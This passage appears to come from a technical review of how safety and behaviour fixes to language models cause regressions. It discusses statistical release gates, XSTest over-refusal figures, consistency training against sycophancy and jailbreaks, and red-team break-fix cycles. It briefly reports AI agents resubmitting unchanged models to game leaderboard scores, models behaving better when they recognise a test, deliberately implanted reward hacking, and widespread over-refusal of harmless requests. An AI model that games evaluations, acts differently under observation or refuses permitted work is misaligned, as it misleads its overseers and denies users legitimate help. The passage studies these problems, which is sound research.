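would then exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. With 40 broken and 60 repaired, it is 400/100 = 4.0, just past that threshold. The evidence for an overall gain is thin, however. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a more cautious version, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. That gives 3.61, just short of the threshold.

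McNemar's test excludes the 900 questions whose result didn't change, because they don't show which version is better. It also measures only the net change, so the statistic would be zero if the update had broken 60 answers and repaired 60.

Comparing the two overall scores as if they came from different questions makes real losses harder to detect. A score of 70% on 500 questions has a 95% interval of about four points either way:

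$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{500}}\approx 0.040.$$

If both versions score about 70% and the developer treats their results as independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 5.7 points either way. If only a tenth of the answers changed between right and wrong, a paired comparison reduces that margin to about 2.8 points. The developer could still easily miss a real loss of one or two points. The developer would need about 8,000 questions to narrow the margin on a single score to one point either way.

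Kübler and colleagues at Amazon developed their test for models compressed to run more efficiently. In one case, it showed that a drop of 0.79 points across several benchmarks was almost certainly real. They also recommend leaving out questions that are unlikely to flip, which nearly halved the size of one benchmark. Leaving out questions is riskier after fine-tuning on human feedback, because the training may break answers that compression never affected.

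Running more tests creates a different problem. If an update has done no harm, ten independent checks at the 5% level still have a

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$$

chance of producing at least one false alarm. A developer can tighten each check to the 0.5% level, which brings the overall chance back to about 5%, but real losses then become harder to detect. Kübler and colleagues offer several ways to combine benchmarks into one decision. Simply pooling all the flips isn't always suitable, because gains on one benchmark can hide a loss on another.

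Repeated attempts can also let a bad update through. If a release gate catches a harmful update 80% of the time and the developer submits it five times, the chance that it passes at least once is 67%, assuming the attempts are independent. AI agents in the ten-failure study similarly resubmitted unchanged models to try for a better score by chance, but only one of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard.

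### How much loss a real gate allows

In that study, Chen and colleagues used a release gate to protect general ability. The gate consisted of 300 college-level questions from MMLU, 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. They rejected a method if its 95% interval on any of these tests fell entirely below the original model's interval.

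That rule allows large losses. Suppose the original model follows the instructions in 70% of the 200 IFEval prompts, which gives an interval of about 63.6% to 76.4%. An updated model that scores 57% has an interval of about 50.1% to 63.9%. The intervals overlap slightly, so the update passes despite a loss of 13 points. The study's appendix similarly reports that a drop has to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points before the gate rejects a method.

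Some fixes passed despite losses nearly that large. IFEval scores fell after all ten reported fixes, and the fixes for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination each lowered them by 9.5 to 12.0 points. The fix for reward hacking lowered the GSM8K score by 10.0 points. But MMLU scores stayed level or rose in eight of the ten runs.

Each drop on its own could be noise by the gate's standard, but all ten scores fell. If nothing had changed and the runs were independent, that would happen only about once in 1,000 times. The runs shared prompts, and some shared the same original model, so the actual chance is higher. The pattern still suggests that the fixes made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

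A paired test would probably have detected the larger drops. Chen and colleagues used the same 200 prompts every time, so they could have counted how many answers flipped from passing to failing and how many flipped the other way. A 10-point loss means 20 more flips to failing than to passing, and McNemar's statistic is then 400 divided by the total number of flips. This is above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, unless at least 105 of the 200 answers flipped, which is unlikely in a model trained for only half an hour.

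Chen and colleagues kept the tests small so that they could check every candidate in minutes. A developer with the same constraint could screen candidates with a small test, then run a much larger one on the few that might be released.

### Showing that a loss is small

Failing to find a loss isn't the same as showing that there is none. Suppose an update breaks 30 of 500 answers and repairs 25, a net loss of one point. McNemar's statistic is only 0.45, so the developer could truthfully report no significant decline. But an approximate 95% interval for the loss is

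$$\frac{b-c}{N}\pm\frac{1.96}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of questions. This runs from a gain of 1.9 points to a loss of 3.9. If the developer had decided beforehand that a loss of two points was the most they could accept, this test wouldn't justify releasing the update.

With 5,000 questions and the same rates of broken and repaired answers, the interval would run from a loss of 0.1 points to a loss of 1.9. The developer would then know that the update did some harm, but that the harm was probably within the limit. In this kind of check, called a *non-inferiority test*, an update passes only if the results show that any harm is probably within the limit, so a small, noisy test leads to rejection instead of approval.

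How much regression to allow depends on the behaviour. A two-point drop in artistic style may be acceptable if the model draws hands better, but a two-point rise in dangerous medical advice probably isn't.

### What the tests miss

The gate did test instruction following, but Chen and colleagues' version of IFEval left out five of the original 25 kinds of instruction, including the requirement to answer in a particular language. A model that had stopped answering in the requested language could therefore have passed the gate. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o also passed its tests before users found it excessively flattering.

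A change in the judge can be mistaken for a change in the model. If the company behind an AI judge updates it between two evaluations, the new version may be stricter, and scores will fall even if the answers are just as good. The developer can avoid this by saving the old model's answers and having the current judge score both sets together. When Chen and colleagues had to replace the original judge for a jailbreak benchmark, they first checked that the new judge reproduced the original's grading. Changing human raters can cause the same problem, because a new group may apply the same instructions differently.

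A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Chen and colleagues used a gate for this in which an AI judge rated each conversation from 1 (no sign of recognition) to 10 (the model states without prompting that it is being tested and explains how it knows). The original GLM and Qwen models averaged 1.000 and 1.002. But a model that recognised the test without showing it in the conversation would still pass.

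## Regressions and side benefits measured in language models

To show that a fix changed some other behaviour, a developer has to compare two models that differ only in the fix. An early example is from 2022, when Ouyang and colleagues turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. In tasks such as summarization, where an answer should draw only on the supplied text, labellers found invented information in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's. Ouyang and colleagues write in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their results section they call the gains small. The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

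When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the two models were about equally toxic, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3, as one would expect from a model that is better at following instructions. InstructGPT did not improve on tests of social bias, and reinforcement learning made such biases worse in DeepMind's Sparrow.

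RLHF also made the model worse at several older language tasks: the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an *alignment tax*. To reduce it, they trained another version with extra updates on GPT-3's pretraining text, maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining}}[\log \pi_\theta(x)],$$

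where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the ordinary next-token training. The extra updates reduced the losses on all these tasks, and the model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It still trailed on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Labellers liked its answers about as much as before, so the repair cost little. Raising $\beta$ instead lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores. That makes sense, because the KL penalty applies to answers to customers' prompts, where the developers wanted the model to change.

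Some side effects probably came from the human judgements. InstructGPT, when asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, answered that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts, and suspect that the reward model therefore learned to favour hedging. An unplanned benefit was that InstructGPT followed instructions in languages other than English and answered questions about code better than GPT-3, although more than 96% of the training data was in English and little of it concerned code. The evidence for this benefit is a handful of examples, with no measured rate.

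### Safe requests that look unsafe

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT to put helpfulness first, even when a user asked for something harmful. Later developers trained their models to decline such requests, and over-refusal became a common regression. The usual test for it is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The safe prompts cover ten types, with 25 prompts each. Some use a word with a harmless second meaning, such as "coke" in "a can of coke", and others ask about violence in video games, historical events or the private details of fictional characters. The researchers changed each safe prompt as little as possible to make an unsafe counterpart, so "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". In the discrimination and privacy categories, each unsafe prompt is the counterpart of two safe ones.

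A developer needs to test a model on both safe and unsafe prompts, because it can get a perfect score on the safe ones by answering everything or on the unsafe ones by refusing everything.

Two researchers read each answer and classified it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, such as a warning against killing time followed by tips for passing the time at an airport. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts with its original system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) and 14% without it. The weights were identical, so the difference came from the system prompt, and a before-and-after test of a fix has to use the same one both times.

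### What safety training does to harmless requests

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, measured how often models refused harmful and harmless prompts during ordinary safety training. They fine-tuned three small models on 20,000 everyday instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. By the end, the two larger models refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, but the models also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. The two rates rose together throughout training. In the early and middle stages, the smallest model had roughly a 10% chance of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms.

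One group of researchers traces over-refusal to the similar gradients of harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes. They add a stage before safety training that pushes apart the model's internal representations of the two kinds of prompt. They report that this reduces over-refusal and preserves safety. They used XSTest's 250 safe prompts in the added stage, so XSTest is no longer a held-out test of their method, but they also evaluated the method on other benchmarks.

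The choice of harmless examples in the training data matters a great deal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained two models that earlier modifications had made unusually willing to answer anything. They trained each model on the same harmful requests, paired with refusals, and varied the harmless examples. One version used about 22,000 general instructions, and the other used 248 requests that GPT-4o had made by removing the harm from the harmful ones. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a request about opening one legally. The table shows averages over three sets of harmful requests and five sets of harmless ones.

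| Model and training | Harmful requests not refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before | 83.4% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3, general examples | 0.5% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3, matched examples | 4.4% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5, before | 85.5% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5, general examples | 0.3% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5, matched examples | 3.2% | 28.5% |

With the general examples, Llama 3 refused 95.75% of a set of school mathematics problems, none of which it had refused before. With the matched examples, it refused 0.99%. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the original level, but their own table shows that the model still refused more on almost every benchmark than it had before the safety training.

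These are also counts of stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which are an imperfect guide to harm because a model can decline without using any of them, or apologize and then answer. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a small Llama model whose answers became less harmful between the first and fifth passes through its training data, according to one automated judge, while it complied with more of the requests, according to another. A developer who counted only refusals would have concluded that the model had become less safe.

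The wording of refusals in the training data also has a large effect on how often a model refuses safe prompts. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) compared ordinary refusals, which open with an apology and then give a reason, with the reason alone. The study used 256 safety examples, and another language model judged the results. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts after training on ordinary refusals, 71% after training on reasons alone, and 80% when those reasons named the specific danger. A model trained on refusals with apologies refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while one trained on reasons alone gave instructions.

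This improvement came with a small loss of safety. After training on reasons alone, Mistral-7B complied with 4% to 6% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 0% to 1% after training on ordinary refusals. The two kinds of training did about equally well on jailbreak tests. Kim and Kim compare safety training methods, so their figures don't measure how much over-refusal each method added to the original model.

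*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) tests a method that trains a model to adopt a helpful but safe role. After this training, Llama3.1-8B fully answered 54% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 30% after ordinary safety fine-tuning, but it still failed to fully answer nearly half of them. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model trained on fixed refusals declined only 9.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. It also declined only 76% of the unsafe ones, so a low rate of over-refusal can come with weaker protection.

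Developers can also repair over-refusal after it appears. *Just Enough Shifts* (2025) presents a method that adjusts a model's internal activity on a small set of wrongly refused prompts. All the tested models answered more harmless prompts and remained safe on harmful ones, as judged by GPT-4o.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

A chatbot may solve a sum correctly but choose a wrong answer if the user claims to like it. It may also refuse a dangerous request but comply when the user presents it as role-play. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) treated both faults as failures to respond consistently when a user adds something irrelevant. They used two methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller Gemma models.

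In *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), the current model answers the plain prompt. A program then adds the misleading cue, and supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to give its original answer to the altered prompt. *Activation consistency training* (ACT) works on the model's internal activity instead. It reduces

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{altered}})-h_{\text{start},t,l}(p_{\text{plain}})\big\rVert^2,$$

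where $h$ is the activity at token $t$ and layer $l$. The comparison covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. Neither method needs human ratings of individual answers, but people still have to choose the prompts and the cues.

The researchers tested sycophancy with multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. BCT raised the share of cases in which Gemma 3 27B resisted the suggestion from 67.8% to 79.5%. The model's accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions rose slightly, from 81.4% to 82.3%. ACT raised accuracy to 83.3%, although it never trains on answers. For Gemini, BCT increased resistance by less (86.0% to 89.2%) and slightly reduced accuracy (90.3% to 89.1%).

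Other attempts to fix the same fault made Gemini worse. When the team fine-tuned it on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, its MMLU accuracy fell to 66.4% and it resisted wrong suggestions less often than before (81.4%). DPO, with the model's plain answer as the preferred one, lowered resistance further, to 73.0%.

The jailbreak experiments used between 830 and 1,330 training examples. Each was a harmful request that the model had refused when asked plainly but answered when a jailbreak was added. Another copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the results. The table shows how Gemini did on one set of jailbreaks, ClearHarm, and on two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful.

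| Training of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jailbreaks that succeeded | XSTest prompts answered | WildJailbreak prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| An older model's answers | 11.2% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

BCT almost eliminated successful jailbreaks on ClearHarm, but the model also stopped answering about a quarter of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. It answered fewer prompts on XSTest too, though that drop is less certain because the test had only 86 prompts and the 95% intervals overlap. Irpan and colleagues added no examples to discourage over-refusal, but they expect such examples would help. They also note that some milder BCT settings caused less over-refusal, with a smaller safety gain.

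BCT may also have reduced Gemini's general knowledge. The model scored 85.4% on MMLU after BCT against jailbreaks, compared with 90.3% without BCT in the sycophancy experiments. If the two tests used the same settings, BCT lowered the score by about five points.

On Gemma 2 27B, ACT cut the jailbreak success rate from 71.3% to 13.5%, and the model answered slightly more of the harmless prompts than before on both tests. Those increases could be noise, but there is no sign of the usual regression, in which a model refuses more harmless prompts. On Gemma 3 27B, ACT cut the jailbreak success rate only from 76.4% to 56.3%.

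Irpan and colleagues trained separate model copies against sycophancy and jailbreaks. They didn't test whether training against one problem also reduced the other.

### Consistency with a bad habit

Consistency training relies on the model's plain answer being a good one. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when it isn't. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to produce 108 models, each with one of four faults. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including ACT and BCT, and measured the fault again.

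Here are the average changes for ACT and BCT, in percentage points. A minus sign means that the fault became rarer.

| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on a misleading pattern in the data | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

ACT increased sycophancy in 18 of 20 runs. BCT increased it in 13 of 20, but that result could easily happen by chance. Automated judges did much of the scoring, and the faults were artificial, so the effects may differ in size for faults that arise in ordinary training.

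Africa and Mani attribute their disagreement with Irpan and colleagues to how the models behaved before training. Irpan and colleagues started with models that usually behaved well on plain prompts, and filtered their data to preserve that behavior. The models in the newer study were already sycophantic, so their answers to plain prompts often were too, and training spread the fault to more prompts. This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit their published example very well. The plain prompt in that example asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and includes no user opinion for the model to agree with. The answer could still contain empty praise, which was common in the sycophantic models' outputs.

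Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1, but hardly changed (−0.2) in the versions that had already had instruction training and RLHF. A developer who starts with a finished chatbot therefore probably faces less danger than the table suggests.

Several of the other methods generate a few answers, score them and train on the highest-scoring one. If bad answers tend to score higher, this selection makes them more common. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are sycophantic and those always score higher than the rest. The highest-scoring of three answers will be sycophantic with probability $1-0.4^3$, or about 94%. Africa and Mani found that scores were only weakly related to most faults, so this effect can't explain most of their results.

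Selection did seem to affect sycophancy, however. Training models on a single answer of their own, without selection, reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and barely changed sycophancy (−0.7). Asking the model to revise its answers before training on them raised sycophancy by 7.8 points, and choosing answers with a separate reward model also raised it. Developers who use human feedback often select training answers this way, so they have reason to test for sycophancy afterwards.

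After consistency training, the faulty models were more willing to help with harmful requests, a regression unrelated to the fault each had been given. Their average score on StrongREJECT, a test of harmful compliance, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, which is still low. The score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

### Less flattery, but few extra refusals

Making a model less sycophantic might also make it better at refusing harmful requests. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, looked for this benefit in three Qwen3.5 base models. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones. In some runs, they strengthened an internal feature linked to sycophancy during training and switched it off afterwards. The feature helped the model produce the sycophantic answers, so training needed to change the weights less.

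The largest model's sycophancy rate was 53.5 percentage points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers, a relative reduction of 62%. Its refusals of harmful requests rose by only 2.1% in relative terms, and the smallest model's refusals fell. Strengthening random features sometimes increased refusals just as much, so the small gains may have been unrelated to sycophancy.

The benefit appeared when Wang and colleagues repeated the harmful requests with a sentence urging the model to comply. Ordinary fine-tuning on flattering answers had made models refuse these requests much less often, and the altered training recovered about 95% of that loss in the largest model. The researchers highlighted versions chosen from several training strengths, which may make the result look better than it is. They also limited how much sycophancy a model learned from bad data, which is a different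 task from removing it from a finished chatbot. A developer who has reduced sycophancy still needs to test refusals directly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Updates to deployed systems usually combine several changes. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

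The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A weighted sum can produce the same effect. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, while the reward from users' ratings scores the flattering reply two points higher. The flattering reply then gets the higher total whenever the ratings have more than half the weight of the main reward.

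OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company decided to release the model. Users' approval was a poor safeguard because the model had been trained partly to increase it.

The episode is good evidence that a sycophantic model can pass extensive testing, but weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of versions with and without the new thumbs ratings, so the ratings might have done little harm on their own.

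### Sensitive conversations and comparisons between releases

In October 2025, OpenAI reported on an update to GPT-5 that targeted three kinds of conversation: signs of psychosis or mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 mental-health experts described good responses, wrote some and rated the model's answers. OpenAI estimated that undesirable answers in actual use fell by 65% to 80%, depending on the kind of conversation.

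Different judges assessed different comparisons:

| Kind of conversation | Acceptable answers, earlier GPT-5 to updated GPT-5 (automated) | Undesirable answers, updated GPT-5 against GPT-4o (clinicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% to 92% | 39% fewer |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 52% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 42% fewer |

The automated scores compare two versions of GPT-5, so they come closer to measuring the effect of the update. The clinicians' ratings are better evidence about quality, but they compare GPT-5 with an older model, and some of the improvement may have come from the change of model. Clinicians also agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases. All three behaviours improved in the same model, but these figures don't show whether it became more likely to treat an ordinary conversation about a bad day as an emergency.

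System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, often compare a model with its predecessor on many behaviours. These comparisons can reveal that a new release is worse at something, but they can't show that a particular fix caused the decline, because the underlying model, the training data and the system prompt may also have changed. Suppose over-refusal falls from 8% to 5% between two releases. A more capable underlying model might have lowered it by five points while a new safety fix raised it by two. The developer could separate the two effects by training the new model without the fix and testing it the same way.

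## How many rounds of feedback it takes

A single project can have one, five or 15 rounds of feedback, depending on what its developers count. Suppose a team decides to repair badly drawn hands. It collects five batches of judgements, each on the latest version of the model, trains on each batch three times, and then releases the result. The team has made one decision, five collections of data, 15 training passes and one release. Only the five collections are rounds, because only they let people judge the effect of the previous update.

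Published papers don't all count feedback in rounds. The "one to four" pieces of human feedback that Sagar and colleagues mention were decisions about which failure to repair. Yang and colleagues trained their image model for five to ten epochs. An epoch usually means one pass through the same training data, but theirs were rounds of feedback, since people judged newly generated pictures each time. The difference matters because extra passes over the same comparisons didn't help Gao and colleagues' reward models.

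Published projects range from one true round to 20. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reports the longest series, 20 rounds in which crowdworkers kept writing new examples to fool a text classifier. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft repeatedly attacked and retrained a family of small language models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulates four rounds of RLHF. Two recent projects led by Shanghai AI Laboratory, *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Safin-1.5* (Zheng, Jin and colleagues, 2026), automate the whole loop.

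| Project | Rounds | New data per round | Judge | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, hands | 5 | 1,000 labels | people | deformed hands | not measured |
| Yang and colleagues, match to the prompt | 10 | about 4,000 comparisons | people | match to the prompt | not measured |
| Wallace and colleagues | 20 | 550 written examples | crowdworkers | accuracy on the same passages | nothing on two other tests |
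| Llama 2-Chat (Meta) | 5 | over 1.4 million comparisons in total | people | helpfulness and safety | rhyming, in one version |
| Haider and colleagues | "several" | not stated | red team and automated judges | harmful answers | no before-and-after figures |
| Wolf and colleagues | 4 | 1,000 comparisons | a larger reward model | simulated human score | that score, with one method |
| *ReSI*, four models | 1 to 3 | 1,088 to 18,579 examples per training stage | GPT-4o | resistance to attacks | science questions, in one model |
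| *Safin-1.5* | 1 | not stated | automated | resistance to attacks | harmless requests answered |

Safe RLHF used three rounds, which is in the same range. The table can't show how much one more round helps, because the projects differ in nearly everything else. Measuring that would take an experiment that holds the amount of data fixed and varies how often the model changes.

### Writing new failures against each version

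Researchers were having people attack each new version of a model before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), people tried to get offensive messages past a classifier meant to catch them. The researchers retrained the classifier on the messages that had fooled it, then let people try again. These messages contained less swearing than existing datasets and relied more on figurative language, negation and knowledge of the world. Classifiers trained on them were harder to fool. Researchers call this method *dynamic adversarial data collection*, "dynamic" because the model changes while people are still attacking it.

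Wallace and colleagues studied what happens when feedback continues for many rounds. Their classifier judged whether a sentence follows from a paragraph, and workers wrote sentences to try to fool it. For example, given a paragraph about Michael Faraday, one worker fooled it with the true sentence "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts." Workers saw the classifier's answer right after writing each sentence, and earned a bonus if it was wrong and other workers agreed on the right answer. After each round, which took about a day, the researchers trained the classifier further on all the data collected so far.

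Two other groups of workers wrote just as many sentences, 11,000 in all. One group had no classifier to fool. The other tried to fool the original classifier, which never changed, so its work was effectively one long round.

On a separate test that experts wrote about the same paragraphs, the classifier trained on ordinary sentences was the most accurate for the first four rounds. By round 20, the classifier trained on attacks against updated versions was ahead, with 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences, whose accuracy was therefore about 79%. It also did significantly better than the classifier trained on attacks against the fixed version.

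Training a different model on the three sets of sentences helps to separate the two effects. ALBERT, a newer model, reached 83.1% accuracy when trained on ordinary sentences, 84.6% on sentences meant to fool the fixed classifier, and 85.8% on sentences meant to fool the updated ones. Trying to fool a classifier therefore added 1.5 points, and updating the classifier added another 1.2, which is a real benefit from repeated rounds but a small one for 19 updates.

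Adversarial sentences also cost about twice as much as ordinary ones, because workers needed longer to write and check them. On this evidence, a developer who can afford only 2,000 examples would do better with ordinary ones. The study used only ten paragraphs, and the extra rounds neither helped nor hurt on two tests with other texts. Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy on their validation data was levelling off, although people still scored 93.2% on the experts' test.

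### Rounds in released language models

Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of Llama 2-Chat (2023), collecting new human comparisons along the way, and gave Llama 3 (2024) six rounds of post-training. The third version of Llama 2-Chat learned only from the second version's answers, and Meta's researchers noticed that it had become worse at writing rhyming lines. They judged this from reading the outputs and did not measure a rate. They then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data.

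Microsoft's process for its Phi-3 models, which have 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, was a "break-fix" cycle with five stages:

1. The developers assembled safety data from public datasets, improved partly with new answers from GPT-4, and from their own examples of risks that Microsoft's red team had reported.
2. They mixed this with ordinary preference data and used it for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO.
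3. They evaluated several candidate versions for safety and general quality, and chose which ones to pass on.
4. A red team that worked independently of the developers probed those candidates for harmful answers. Software generated and scored many of the attacks, and people checked the scores and corrected them.
5. The developers listed the weaknesses that the tests and the red team had exposed, and used the list to plan the next cycle's training.

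Haider and colleagues report that harmful answers fell by 75% on average after "several rounds", but they don't give the number of rounds. They measured the fall on prompts that the red team had used. Some of the training data targeted risks that the same team had found, so the result may be weak evidence about new kinds of attack. The prompts were also designed to provoke harmful answers, so the rates of harmful answers were much higher than in ordinary use. Haider and colleagues write that the cycle mitigated many more risks than a single fine-tuning job typically could, but they report no comparison with a single job on the same data.

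They also ran XSTest, with its safe and unsafe prompts, on the finished models and several competitors:

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 81.5% | 2.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 0.8% |

Phi-3-small refused 66 of the 250 safe prompts. There are no XSTest scores from before the break-fix rounds, so we can't tell whether the rounds caused this. Haider and colleagues describe a trade-off in which models that refuse more harmful prompts also refuse more harmless ones. That holds for most of the table, but Llama 3 refused slightly more unsafe prompts than Phi-3-medium while refusing only 6 safe ones, compared with Phi-3-medium's 31. So repeated safety training doesn't have to lead to a high rate of over-refusal.

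### Automated rounds with a gate

In *ReSI*, software does the work of both the red team and the developers. Each round starts with automated attacks on the current model. GPT-4o scores the answers from 1 to 5, and only those that fully comply with a harmful request, with a score of 5, count as failures. The system tries out combinations of attack data and training methods in short pilot runs, then trains the two most promising combinations in full. A candidate has to pass this gate:

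$$g>0,\qquad B\ge B_0-0.03,\qquad I\ge I_0-0.03.$$

Here $g$ is the fall in the attack success rate compared with the current model, $B$ is the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the candidate fully answers, and $I$ is its score for following instructions. $B_0$ and $I_0$ are the original model's scores. The eligible candidate with the largest $g$ becomes the target of the next round. If no candidate is eligible, the loop stops and keeps the last accepted model.

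Zheng and colleagues ran the loop on four models. The attacks in this table come from X-Teaming, an automated method that adapts over several turns of conversation. X-Teaming was not used in training.

| Model | Accepted rounds | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts answered | Instructions followed | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 80.5% to 17.0% | 96.0% to 98.8% | 94.5% to 93.2% | 83.8% to 86.9% |
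| Ministral 3 14B | 2 | 100% to 27.7% | 96.0% to 93.2% | 86.5% to 84.8% | 71.2% to 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 98.7% to 37.7% | 96.4% to 98.4% | 95.8% to 93.7% | 87.4% to 88.4% |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 64.8% to 43.4% | 88.4% to 85.6% | 90.1% to 88.3% | 72.2% to 73.7% |

That is an average gain of 20 to 36 points per accepted round. Zheng and colleagues compare only the original and final models, so the first round may have gained much more than the last. The fall in successful attacks is still impressive, because all four models ended up more resistant to X-Teaming than GPT-5.6-Luna, the most resistant frontier model in the comparison, at 56.7%.

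The evidence that little else changed is weaker. The harmless prompts and instructions in the gate overlap with those in the final evaluation, so these columns are not a held-out test, as the researchers acknowledge. A gate also can't detect losses in areas it doesn't test. Ministral lost five points on science questions, about ten questions out of 198, and the gate did not include science.

Zheng and colleagues describe in detail one rejection from a later round on Qwen. A version trained on 4,092 examples followed the instructions in 92% of the test prompts, down from the original model's 98%, and failed the gate. The system then continued training that version with reinforcement learning, rewarding both safe answers and full answers to harmless requests. The result scored 96% and passed, and was also safer. But the test had only 50 prompts, so the scores of 92%, 98% and 96% represent 46,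 49 and 48 prompts. The gate allows a drop of three points, so a candidate may lose one prompt but not two, and chance could easily decide a close case.

The same record shows that a round with more data can turn out worse. One kind of attack succeeded 16% of the time against a pilot model trained on 1,022 examples, and 26% of the time against a version trained on four times as many. The mix of data and the length of training had also changed, so the extra examples may not be the cause.

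*Safin-1.5* reports what appears to be a single round of the same loop. The team started from a version of Safin-1 from which it had removed some hazardous knowledge. After the round, the success rate of one kind of attack fell from 64% to 14%. However, the share of 250 harmless XSTest prompts that the model fully answered also fell, from 95.2% to 86.8%. The share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 92.6% to 87.1%. Its score on a test of hazardous biology knowledge, where lower is safer, rose from 40.8% to 43.7%, so a little of the removed knowledge may have come back.

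If the team used the same three-point tolerance as in *ReSI*, the gate should have stopped the first two losses. Perhaps the validation sample was too small to reveal them, or the team measured losses against the older Safin-1, which had scored 88.4% and 85.6%. Compared with those scores, the new model is within the tolerance on harmless prompts and slightly better at following instructions. The paper mainly compares the new model with Safin-1 and describes the decrease in answers to harmless requests as small. A gate can therefore pass a large regression if it compares the new model with an earlier, weaker one.

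### Why later rounds add less

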